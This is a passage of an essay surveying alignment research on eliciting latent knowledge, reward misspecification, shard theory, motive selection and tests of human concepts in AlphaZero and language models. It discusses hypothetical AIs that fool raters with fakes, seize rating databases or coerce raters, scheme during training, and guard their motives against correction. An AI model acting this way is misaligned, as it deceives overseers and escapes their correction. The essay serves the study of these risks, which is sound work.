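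His idea is to treat the frames of the video as the parts of the world and look for information that many of them share. The diamond's appearance is one example, since a small flaw visible in one frame should be visible in others. Suppose the predictor expects a screen to cover the camera halfway through. A flaw in the real diamond would then help predict the early frames but not the later ones, unless the picture on the screen reproduces that flaw. The predictor's probabilities would therefore show that the early and late frames depict different objects, even if both look like diamonds to the owner.

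This works only if the fake is imperfect, because a screen that copied every flaw would leave the connection between early and late frames intact. An efficient predictor might also never model what happens behind the screen, since it only has to predict what the camera records. Wentworth suggests that researchers could then run their own simulation of events, using what the predictor has learned about how objects move. He also lists a more basic gap, which is that the mathematics he had at the time would combine the diamond, the wall and the lighting into a single summary, and he didn't yet know how to separate them.

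### Gao's case against pointing

Christiano and his co-authors observe that people who expect things to go well in practice usually hold one of two views. Some think it will be easy to get honest answers, even from very capable systems. Others accept that it will eventually be hard, but think weaker systems will be enough to get people through the dangerous period. Gao's 2023 tree example is an argument against the first view.

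Gao had once been more optimistic. He had thought that language models would learn human values from all their human data, and that developers would then only have to point to those values. Alignment researchers call this retargeting the search. He changed his mind because, as his tree example shows, prediction rewards a good copy of the procedure people use, including the ways it can be fooled. An AI pointed at that procedure can satisfy it with fakes, as the robot hand did when it only appeared to hold a ball.

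Perhaps, then, developers should aim at what the person is trying to pick out. Gao considers defining a real tree as whatever the person would call a tree after improving her idea of one in ways she would endorse, such as studying a biology textbook. He points out that her views might never settle, or might settle on something other than real trees. The process might also take an extremely long time, because she is sometimes irrational and her intelligence is limited. So there may be no well-defined concept to aim at, and even if there is one, there is little reason to expect a model trained on text to learn it.

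This objection seems stronger for some concepts than for others. We can tell that papier-mâché isn't a tree without knowing where biology will end up, and ARC restricts itself to clear questions to avoid cases where we would need to know that. It is much less obvious that people's ideas of a good life would settle if they studied for long enough, or that everyone would reach the same view.

Gao says that telling a model that understands English to use real trees, and not things that look like trees, "just passes the buck." Something inside the model still has to connect the words "real tree" with the model's own picture of the world, and that connection is what the developers were looking for. He imagines a person in a room with a computer that predicts the camera's video by simulating every molecule. When asked what is actually going on, she understands the question but still has to find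 the tree in the simulation. A language model may be in her position. If translating its picture of the world is complicated, and training never required it to do so, it won't have learned how.

The same argument applies to Barnett's suggestion that people could use GPT-4's answers as a specification of human values. A model can talk sensibly about whether an outcome is good because people have written a lot about such outcomes. But its answers may come from its model of what people say rather than from whatever it uses to predict what will happen.

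Gao expects the gap to grow as models become more capable. He thinks a superhuman AI might use most of its network to predict the world in terms that no person would recognise, and a separate part to model people in terms closer to their own. He gives some reasons to think that language models already work in unfamiliar ways. They have to predict log files and other text that no person wrote. The word "tree" can reach the model as any of four unrelated tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes before it, yet all the meanings of "tree" share those tokens. Most neurons also look like gibberish to researchers, though he doesn't put much weight on this because he thinks researchers may eventually learn to read them.

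These observations are weaker than the rest of the argument. They show that the task and its inputs are strange, but a network can still form a familiar concept in its middle layers from strange inputs. The better reason to expect a gap is that Wentworth's case for shared concepts depends on the learner having limited capacity. A learner that could track more detail would have less need for the summaries that people use.

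### How many answers would single out the truth?

Many people feel that the truth should be easy to specify. Gao discusses an argument for this by the machine learning researcher Collin Burns, and calls it excellent. The argument starts from a list of questions too hard for any person, together with the correct answers. A human simulator would fail on them, because people don't know the answers, but a direct translator could answer any that the model had worked out. If such a list would be enough to pick out the translator, then specifying the translator takes no more information than the list contains. This holds even if nobody knows the answers. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so ten well-chosen answers could reduce a thousand candidates to one.

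This is a claim about the amount of information needed, and Gao accepts that it may be correct. He replies that something with a short description can require an enormous amount of computation. For example, "the prime factors of this 600-digit number" identifies those factors completely, but finding them may be far beyond any computer. Similarly, a short list of answers might pick out the translator in principle, even though the translator would be a huge and complicated part of a neural network. Training adjusts parameters a little at a time, and what it finds depends on how easily a network can implement something, not on how briefly someone could describe it. In the tree example too, the 330 bits are a fair measure of what the labels contribute, but "simpler" has to mean simpler for a network to learn.

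Gao's example of a superhuman question was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved it in November 2026. The hypothesis would still have been a poor test. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so the conclusion surprised nobody, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains. A reporter that answered "true" before the proof might have drawn on what the model had worked out or on what mathematicians believed. A question that most experts had answered wrongly would distinguish these possibilities much better.

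In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to find truth inside language models by looking for a consistent direction in the activations, one where a statement and its negation don't both come out true. Burns expected a very capable model to have only a few such features, perhaps one for what people believe, one for what the model itself believes and one for what a misaligned AI would say. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects that language models are very good at playing roles, so they might have hundreds of these features, each combining a different political or religious outlook with superhuman knowledge.

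This makes surprisingly little difference to the amount of information needed. If each yes-or-no answer rules out about half of the remaining candidates, two answers are enough to choose among three candidates and nine are enough to choose among 300. The harder part is finding questions on which the candidates disagree and whose answers people can eventually check.

### The replies to Gao

One reader of Gao's post took the second of the two optimistic views. The reader suggested that if the aim is only to build an honest AI that accepts correction and helps to design its successor, perhaps the AI can use the procedure people actually follow, mistakes included, as long as nobody optimises too hard against that procedure. Gao agreed this was plausible, but said he was thinking about extremely superhuman systems. This large concession makes his argument one about how far a proxy can be optimised,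 and Shah could accept that argument without giving up his hope that people will improve the pointer as AI improves.

The same reader asked whether an AI that began with ordinary human judgements would drift any further from the ideal than a human society would over time. Gao answered that people would endorse some kinds of drift and not others, and that drift wasn't his main concern. The AI he describes goes wrong without changing its goal, because fakes satisfied that goal from the start.

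Another reader thought that the argument applied only to models that do nothing but predict text. Developers would eventually train language models to act in real environments, with a person giving rewards. To earn her approval for cutting down a tree, a model would have to learn which things in the world her words refer to. Training would then give the model the ability to find out what people mean, and developers would only have to locate that ability and check that it was robust.

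Gao didn't think this changed anything. The person giving the rewards still uses a procedure that can be fooled. The model could cut down her tree, put a papier-mâché one in its place, and earn the same approval as if it had left the tree alone.

Each of them is right about a different question. A model that handles axes and trees will probably learn the difference between wood and papier-mâché, which it especially needs if it makes fakes. Training in the real world therefore makes the network more likely to contain the concept of a real tree. But the reward depends on what the person notices, so it doesn't favour that concept over "what she will accept as a tree" when she is fooled.

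Gao sees a way for things to go well, and says a sizeable part of his remaining optimism depends on it. Some concepts may be useful to almost any mind, so that even a very alien model of the world contains something close to "actually a tree", or something that translates into it easily. With good enough supervision, it might then be easier for the network to answer from its own best picture of the world than to model the person asking. In the tree example, this would mean that the labeller mistook few fakes for real trees and that "real tree" was much easier for the network to use than a model of the labeller. He worries, though, because he expects the systems for which this matters most to have the concepts least like ours.

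## 2022 to 2023: which internal concept feedback turns into a goal

Even if Gao's worry is unfounded and a superhuman AI has concepts of both real trees and what people will accept as trees, human feedback could turn either concept into the AI's goal. Much of the argument about which one it would be goes back to item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

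In item 20, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A learner that predicts ratings as well as possible will therefore predict the errors too, including the high scores raters give when something has fooled them. A better learner wouldn't help, because the errors come from the raters. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what earns high ratings would kill people. One reader gave the example of asking people how much to spend to save a single child from leukaemia. The reader thought most people would answer that no amount is too high, and that teaching an AI that this is true would be lethal.

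In item 20, Yudkowsky explains why an AI that wants high ratings would be deadly, but he doubts that feedback would even produce one. Elsewhere in the list, he argues that training a system hard on an objective doesn't make it adopt that objective, just as natural selection didn't make people care about spreading their genes.

### How wrong a goal can safely be

Eli Tyre, who writes on the forum LessWrong, told Wentworth that he didn't understand item 20. Their conversation became *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre understood that feedback can train an AI to mislead its raters, but not why predictable errors had to be fatal. He thought that if a reward model was slightly wrong in some places, we would lose only a little value in those places.

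Wentworth replied that an approximate goal is fine as long as it is roughly right everywhere. A short calculation shows why. Let f be the true value of a plan and a the AI's estimate of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than C. The AI chooses the plan with the highest estimate, so:

f(chosen) ≥ a(chosen) − C ≥ a(best) − C ≥ f(best) − 2C

The chosen plan is never more than 2C worse than the truly best one, however many plans the AI compares. A single plan with a far larger error removes this guarantee, and a more powerful search is more likely to find such a plan. Wentworth allowed an exception for plans that are very bad both in the AI's estimate and in reality, since the AI will usually avoid them.

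Tyre offered a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards light, easy books. He saw page count as a merely imprecise measure. But the example fits Wentworth's rule, because page count was never even roughly the right measure of what he got from light books.

Another reader, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, said the rule was too strict. The reader argued that even very large errors need not spoil the search if they are independent of true value and rare enough compared with extremely good outcomes, but acknowledged that independence was the weakest assumption.

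Wentworth thought human ratings already fail his test in ordinary life. He said queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memories of it. As he recalled the research, people underestimate how much a long commute affects their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury.

### Two concepts and one source of reward

Tyre then imagined giving an AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, along with near misses such as going camping and hating it. His own idea of happiness is vague, so the AI wouldn't have to match it exactly, only avoid mistakes that would horrify him. He wouldn't mind if the happy people were computer emulations, but he would be appalled if they went through the motions of having fun without being conscious. A trillion examples might be enough to rule out every mistake of that kind.

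Wentworth agreed that the AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thought it would do so even without labels. He thought things might turn out all right if developers could aim the AI's planning at that concept. But he expected training on ratings to aim it at the AI's concept of the rating process instead. When high ratings and happiness diverge during training, the AI earns more reward by pursuing high ratings.

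This is the labelling problem from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", applied to goals instead of answers. Here too, perfect raters would remove the pressure towards the wrong goal but wouldn't guarantee that the AI learns the right one.

Once people deploy the AI, it has many more ways to get high ratings. Wentworth described three things that its concept of the rating process might refer to:

- **A hypothetical person who judges snapshots of the world.** The AI perfects whatever a camera would see at those places and times, and does whatever it likes with the rest of the universe to achieve this.
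- **The actual raters, in a building somewhere.** The AI locks them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button.
- **The place where the software records the ratings.** The AI takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up entries. Wentworth regards this as the luckier outcome, although the AI might go on to fill the universe with such databases.

Tyre pointed out that raters would severely punish any AI that tried putting people in the suits in a training simulation. Wentworth answered that an AI with a good model of its training would know that the simulated people don't produce its ratings, and would leave them alone because the real raters would disapprove. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to put the real raters in suits. The AI would need only an accurate picture of where its ratings come from, not a long-term plan or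 any intention to deceive.

### How far a lesson should generalise

Tyre still doubted that such an AI would care only about the rating process. Early in training, it wouldn't have a detailed model of that process. It would learn that stabbing, shooting and freezing people are bad, and it might arrive at a general rule against violating anyone's bodily autonomy. Tyre thought this rule was easier to discover than a theory of how raters behave, so the AI could adopt it first.

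He also saw that this hope would be hard to fulfil, because the AI's motives have to generalise far enough to cover situations nobody has thought of, but not so far that its goal becomes whatever best explains the ratings. An AI that generalises too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives and then try a knife with a birch handle. If it generalises too far, it treats every lesson as evidence about what raters reward, and the rule against harming people no longer constrains it.

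In reply, Wentworth distinguished between built-in urges and planning towards a concept. He thought a system is general roughly to the extent that it relies on planning. He saw people as a mix of both and expected AI to have fewer urges, at least if it becomes extremely capable during training rather than through a later improvement such as better prompts. Tyre wasn't sure, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general to him, yet he guessed that it was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

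Tyre did find one encouraging precedent in evolution, which gave people a concept of social status and made them pursue it, even in careers that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. He admitted that he might be calling status the target only because people ended up pursuing it. He accepted Wentworth's argument as a good guess about superintelligence, but expected actual superintelligence to be strange in ways nobody had predicted.

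### Reward strengthens whatever produced it

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, gave a stronger version of Tyre's objection a year earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce such agents. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to make some actions more likely in some situations, and this strengthens the thinking that led to those actions.

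For example, a person might press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is responding to rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens those responses. It may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened any thoughts about pressing it. The robot may even avoid the button, because making itself care about button-pressing would lead it to put away less rubbish.

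In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours robots that seek red objects as much as robots that seek reward.

Turner's answer works while the candidate goals coincide, but Wentworth's argument is about cases where they differ, such as when a rater has been fooled. In those cases training favours one goal over the other. Turner can still say that the agent may never encounter them. Theorems that guarantee the highest-reward behaviour assume that the agent explores everything. If people explored everything, a big enough reward for taking cocaine on the other side of the world would eventually send you there. Real agents never try most of the things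 they could do, and training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

Turner's other defence is timing, which he illustrates in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) with a story where the aim is an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds to set aside the complexity of human values, so the AI killing everyone doesn't count as a failure.

First, the AI learns the concept of a diamond from a lot of general data and from human demonstrations. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. At this stage the AI doesn't know that it is in training, so it can't fake the right response. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be one that makes the AI treat a nearby diamond as a reason to approach. Later, the developers put diamonds at the end of mazes, chess games and increasingly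 hard tasks.

The AI also acquires motives to gain power, win games and earn human approval, but only the diamond motive grows stronger with every task. Turner calls these motives shards, meaning influences on decisions that particular situations activate. By the time the AI understands its own training, it mainly wants diamonds. It then protects that motive, because losing it would mean fewer diamonds.

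Turner also explains why this AI wouldn't try to fool itself. If you want to spend time with your friends, you don't try to convince yourself that you are with them, because you foresee that you would just be daydreaming. Likewise, an AI that judges its plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce will reject a plan to fool itself. But this safeguard works only if the AI already has the intended goal, rather than the goal of getting a rater's approval.

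### Soares's reply

Nate Soares responded in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that he doubted the training would produce a capable AI with the right motive. He argued that a robot trained only on tasks about diamonds never really learns to think, and that tasks hard enough to teach it to think also strengthen other motives, such as understanding the world and using memory efficiently. He also argued that the robot might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds, rather than the existence of diamonds.

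Soares worried most about what happens when the AI reflects on its motives and tries to resolve the conflicts between them, because the strongest motive may not win. For example, someone who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group may also feel faintly uneasy about it, and may decide on reflection that the unease was right. Even if the AI had a diamond motive, Soares expected it to end up filling the universe with something other than diamond.

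Turner agreed that the diamond motive might not form properly, and called this a main way his story could fail. But he saw no reason why other motives should replace it rather than exist alongside it. He argued that an AI that chooses mainly by how many diamonds it expects would refuse to adopt values that lead to none. He thought people reject the pleasure of mockery on reflection because it conflicts with other strong motives, while a desire for diamonds need not conflict with any. He still considered the general worry legitimate.

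One commenter thought the motives most closely tied to reflection itself, such as the urge to do science or gain power, would win. Having an urge to eat ice cream whenever you see it is very different from believing that eating it is morally valuable. When people think about how to live, many treat the urge as something to plan around, and an AI might treat its diamond motive the same way.

Two others argued about whether people's wish for children survives greater intelligence and power. Birth rates fall as education and income rise, and contraception lets people have sex without conceiving. Yet most people in rich countries aren't giving up children for the sake of education. The comparison supports Turner because the wish for children survives, but it also supports Soares because new options can greatly weaken the wish's effects.

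### What would make an early motive last

Turner's defence works only if the good motive forms before the AI learns to care about reward. He later withdrew his argument that it would. In a reassessment on his website, TurnTrout, he explains that he had expected AI to develop as people do, who come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning starts, so they may have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

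Turner adds that his essay was not about most of what people call reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests, which narrows the claim he was defending. A robot that builds convincing fake trees, for instance, may not be pursuing the reward signal itself.

The early motive also has to survive later training, and a head start may not be enough. As an invented example, suppose that after early training an AI's motive not to harm people has 1,000 times as much influence as its motive to please raters, and that each case in which pleasing the raters earns more reward reduces this ratio by 1%. The two motives become equal after about 700 such cases, or about 700,000 training episodes if one episode in 1,000 is such a case. If the AI never tries the behaviour that would fool the raters, the two motives never become equal.

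A commenter on the diamond story questioned whether the established motive would have even this much of an advantage in a large network. Each update changes a larger network's parameters less, so the order of the updates may matter less. Training might also strengthen every motive that would have helped, not just the one already controlling behavior. The commenter acknowledged that larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore the effect. A successful motive might also take over parts of the network that competing motives would need.

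An AI that understands its situation might protect an early motive on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes compares this to his own refusal to try cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. An AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Tyre had imagined an AI that pleases its raters during training so that they won't alter its kinder motives, though he called this scenario bizarre. An AI with bad motives could use the same tactic to avoid correction.

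### When developers should stop changing what an AI wants

Developers could instead stop the training that shapes an AI's motives before a wrong motive takes over. Byrnes analyses this idea for a hypothetical AI modelled on the brain, in which one process learns about the world while another adjusts the AI's desires to predict reward. The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the reward, including its errors, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. Developers could pause the process that adjusts desires and let the AI keep learning about the world.

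Stopping early helps only if the AI learns the good motive first, and Byrnes doubts that it would. Suppose the good motive is "don't mislead people" and the bad one is "don't get caught misleading people". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so the good one isn't obviously simpler. He expects the AI to learn the bad one first, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. If so, training would go wrong from the first update.

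*What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a similar case, a chatbot with a separate component, called a critic, that learns to predict reward from the chatbot's internal thoughts. The critic might learn to mark down text that conflicts with what the chatbot believes, which would amount to valuing honesty. But whenever a lie goes unnoticed and earns a high reward, this rule predicts wrongly and training weakens it. The critic could instead mark down text that conflicts with what the *user* believes. That rule is about as simple and predicts reward better, so the critic will probably learn it.

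Unlike this chatbot, current language models have no separate critic and start out by imitating human reasoning. The essay credits much of their good behaviour to that imitation, which favours Turner's side of the argument, but leaves open how long the effect would last under more reinforcement learning.

Stopping too early, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting, also has dangers. Suppose developers find the concept "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it the AI's goal and prevent further changes. The concept is a set of associations, and new situations can bring them into conflict. For example, they may conflict over whether it is good for an unhappy religious fundamentalist to lose his faith. A person would keep consulting her own moral reactions until she reached a view. The AI has the concept but lacks the reactions that people use to extend it to new cases, so Byrnes expects it to make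 mistakes that would seem obvious to us.

He thinks that human compassion partly avoids both problems. In his theory, people learn what compassion responds to mainly when other people are present, and they don't unlearn it when nobody is there. He says this is why most people don't gradually learn to exploit absent friends. One commenter replied that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them, and that culture and argument had extended people's sympathies. The commenter thought that models such as Claude may already be able to extend moral ideas in a similar way.

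### Which motives training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) brings these predictions into a single framework. A motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For instance, suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score. A motive to write correct programs earns less than the maximum if some of the tests are wrong, or if the reward model prefers something else. Three kinds of motive can earn the maximum:

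- **Fitness-seeking:** the AI wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected, such as influence over how the deployed system behaves. Wentworth's AI that pursues high ratings is similar.
- **Scheming:** the AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later, like Bensinger's pi calculator.
- **A patchwork:** the AI has many narrow motives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour. Turner's shards could add up to this.

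All three can earn full reward, so reward alone can't determine which one an AI will have. Other factors matter, such as how simple a motive is, how quickly the AI can act on it and what the model absorbed before reinforcement learning. There are a great many possible long-term goals, and nearly all of them would give an AI a reason to scheme. Patchworks are quick to use but do worse in unfamiliar situations, so varied training tends to replace them with something more general.

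A flawed reward puts the motives that developers intend at a disadvantage but doesn't rule them out. Training doesn't optimise behaviour perfectly, and many current models probably finish it without using some tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. An AI could also have mostly the intended motives, plus a few narrow ones for the cases where the reward is wrong. Developers can make the intended motives more likely by correcting the reward, or by changing the training instructions to match what the reward favours, so that a model doesn't lose reward by obeying them.

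A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the most important thing missing from the framework is the effect of an AI's own reflection. Soares had raised the same issue with Turner.

Developers can tell some of the framework's motives apart by making an AI a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An AI that wants to keep its influence will try to hide this by refusing. An AI that has really adopted the developers' goal will also refuse.

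## 2022 to 2026: tests for human concepts inside capable systems

Much of the argument about goals rests on the assumption that a very capable AI will have human concepts that training can target. Gao doubted that the most capable systems would have them. Researchers can check this in chess, because programs have long played it far better than people.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. If it has human concepts, it arrived at them independently, whereas a network trained on human text might have copied them. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would predict that AlphaZero has such concepts.

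### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players use. They wrote 116 of these as small programs, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They added parts of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, such as those for king safety and how freely the pieces can move. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested most of the probes on 30,000 other positions. They probed every layer at many points in training, and also probed the raw board and an untrained network for comparison.

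For many concepts, the probes' accuracy was low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy rose over the first ten or so of the 20 layers and then levelled off. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from how many more of each kind of piece one side had than the other. By about 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth far more than a pawn.

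AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones, and in places the match weakened as AlphaZero improved. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate during AlphaZero's training and then less so. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Some of the probes' mistakes came from differences between Stockfish's concepts and AlphaZero's. In the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish leaves exchanges to a separate search, but AlphaZero's network seems to look ahead and allow for them.

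Networks with similar concepts can also choose very different moves. In one opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two AlphaZero training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while two other runs strongly favored the other reply.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts became harder to detect in the later layers of another strong engine, a network built like a language model that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Their probes detected six strategic concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the network's processing becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. The drop may instead occur because the last layers turn an assessment into a move, which no longer requires the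 concept to be in a form that a simple probe can read.

They also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. When they trained their best kind of probe on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960, its accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. The engine also plays Chess960 much worse, so some of what looked like a general concept probably depended on familiar positions.

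### Concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. A candidate concept was a direction v in the activations that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

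at each step, where z stands for the activations. Among the directions that met these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which favours directions that use few neurons.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. For each one, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. It removed those that were not consistently easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games.

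Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
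| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from matching AlphaZero's choice in 13 of 52 puzzles to matching it in 24 of 51. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near Black's king, and four moves later that weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move.

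Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the solutions may only have taught the players to look for strange moves. The researchers also couldn't say exactly what the examples of a concept had in common. Still, the study suggests that experts can learn something from a superhuman system that neither they nor the researchers can put into words. The team kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge people could learn.

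Such knowledge remains difficult to put into words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, scored language models' explanations of engine moves by how well the ideas in them carried over to new positions. The models did poorly, often describing surface features of the board. The average score nearly tripled with a method that had the models look for properties present after one move but not after another.

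AlphaZero is good evidence that a superhuman system can have human concepts without learning from people, but chess leaves out what makes values difficult. The rules determine who has won, the network sees the entire board, and nothing in the game corresponds to honesty or a good life. AlphaZero's reward also came from real results, so it couldn't earn reward by convincing a judge that it had won when it hadn't.

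### Whether different networks come to see the world alike

The rules of chess may make certain concepts hard to avoid. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the much broader claim that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The paper suggested that this happens because few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are better at finding them, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

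To test this, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For every picture they found the ten most similar pictures, and for its caption the ten most similar captions, then counted how many items the two lists shared:

score = average of (neighbours in common ÷ 10)

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The score reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

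"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that models can't converge if their data contain different information. It is hard to see, for example, how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper's mathematical argument assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. That assumption looks least plausible for the abstract concepts that matter most to alignment.

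Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate similarity scores between networks. Networks with longer lists of activations look more alike by chance on many measures, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. The team corrected for this by shuffling the captions to measure how unrelated pictures and captions would score. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for one based on shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

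Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse, because in a small collection two models may match an item to the same neighbour when nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model might match a car to others photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to others about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

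Another test, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), links all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length. The links increasingly match across models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also argued that Koepke's result is at least partly due to scale, because the ten nearest items in a huge collection are much closer than the ten nearest in a small one. Overlap stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection.

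Shi and colleagues also questioned Gröger's negative result. The trend that disappeared in Gröger's analysis was measured by comparing the best-matching layers. When Shi's team compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall picture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar activations might reflect accidental correlations, and suggests testing what models can do with their representations.

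The level of detail matters to the dispute about pointing. Agreement about broad categories could help developers find a concept that separates trees from cars, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could separate a real tree from a papier-mâché one.

### How language models' concepts compare with people's

Networks could also have concepts that are similar to each other's but different from ours. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychology experiments in which people had sorted and rated 1,049 items in 34 categories. The team grouped the items by the similarity of the models' activations. The best layers scored about 0.55 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories.

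People also think some members of a category are better examples than others. A robin seems more typical of birds than a penguin does. Shani and colleagues tested whether models placed typical items closer to the category's name. For most models that generate text, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.15. The test is crude, because a model could represent typicality in some way other than closeness to a word. It also required access to the models' internals, which ruled out leading closed models.

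Abstract concepts matter more for human values than concrete ones. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, what came to mind for words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into kinds, such as feelings, social situations and word associations, and compared the mix with that in people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. The models relied more on word associations and mentioned feelings less than people did. They resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

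The models did far better when the question named what to look for. When asked to rate words on 14 scales, including emotion and morality, the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models seem to have much of the information about these concepts, but don't use it as people do unless asked. That is a problem for inferring a model's motives from its answers to questions about morality.

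### Looking for the truth without human labels

Even if a model has the right concepts, people still need to find out what it considers true. Christiano and colleagues argued that training a model on human answers might only teach it to report what people believe. Schut's team avoided human labels by contrasting preferred moves with rejected ones. Collin Burns argued that methods without labels should also work on superhuman systems, according to the LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*.

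Burns and colleagues' 2022 method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question into a pair of texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for "no", so that a probe couldn't simply read the last word. They then trained a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), to minimise the average of

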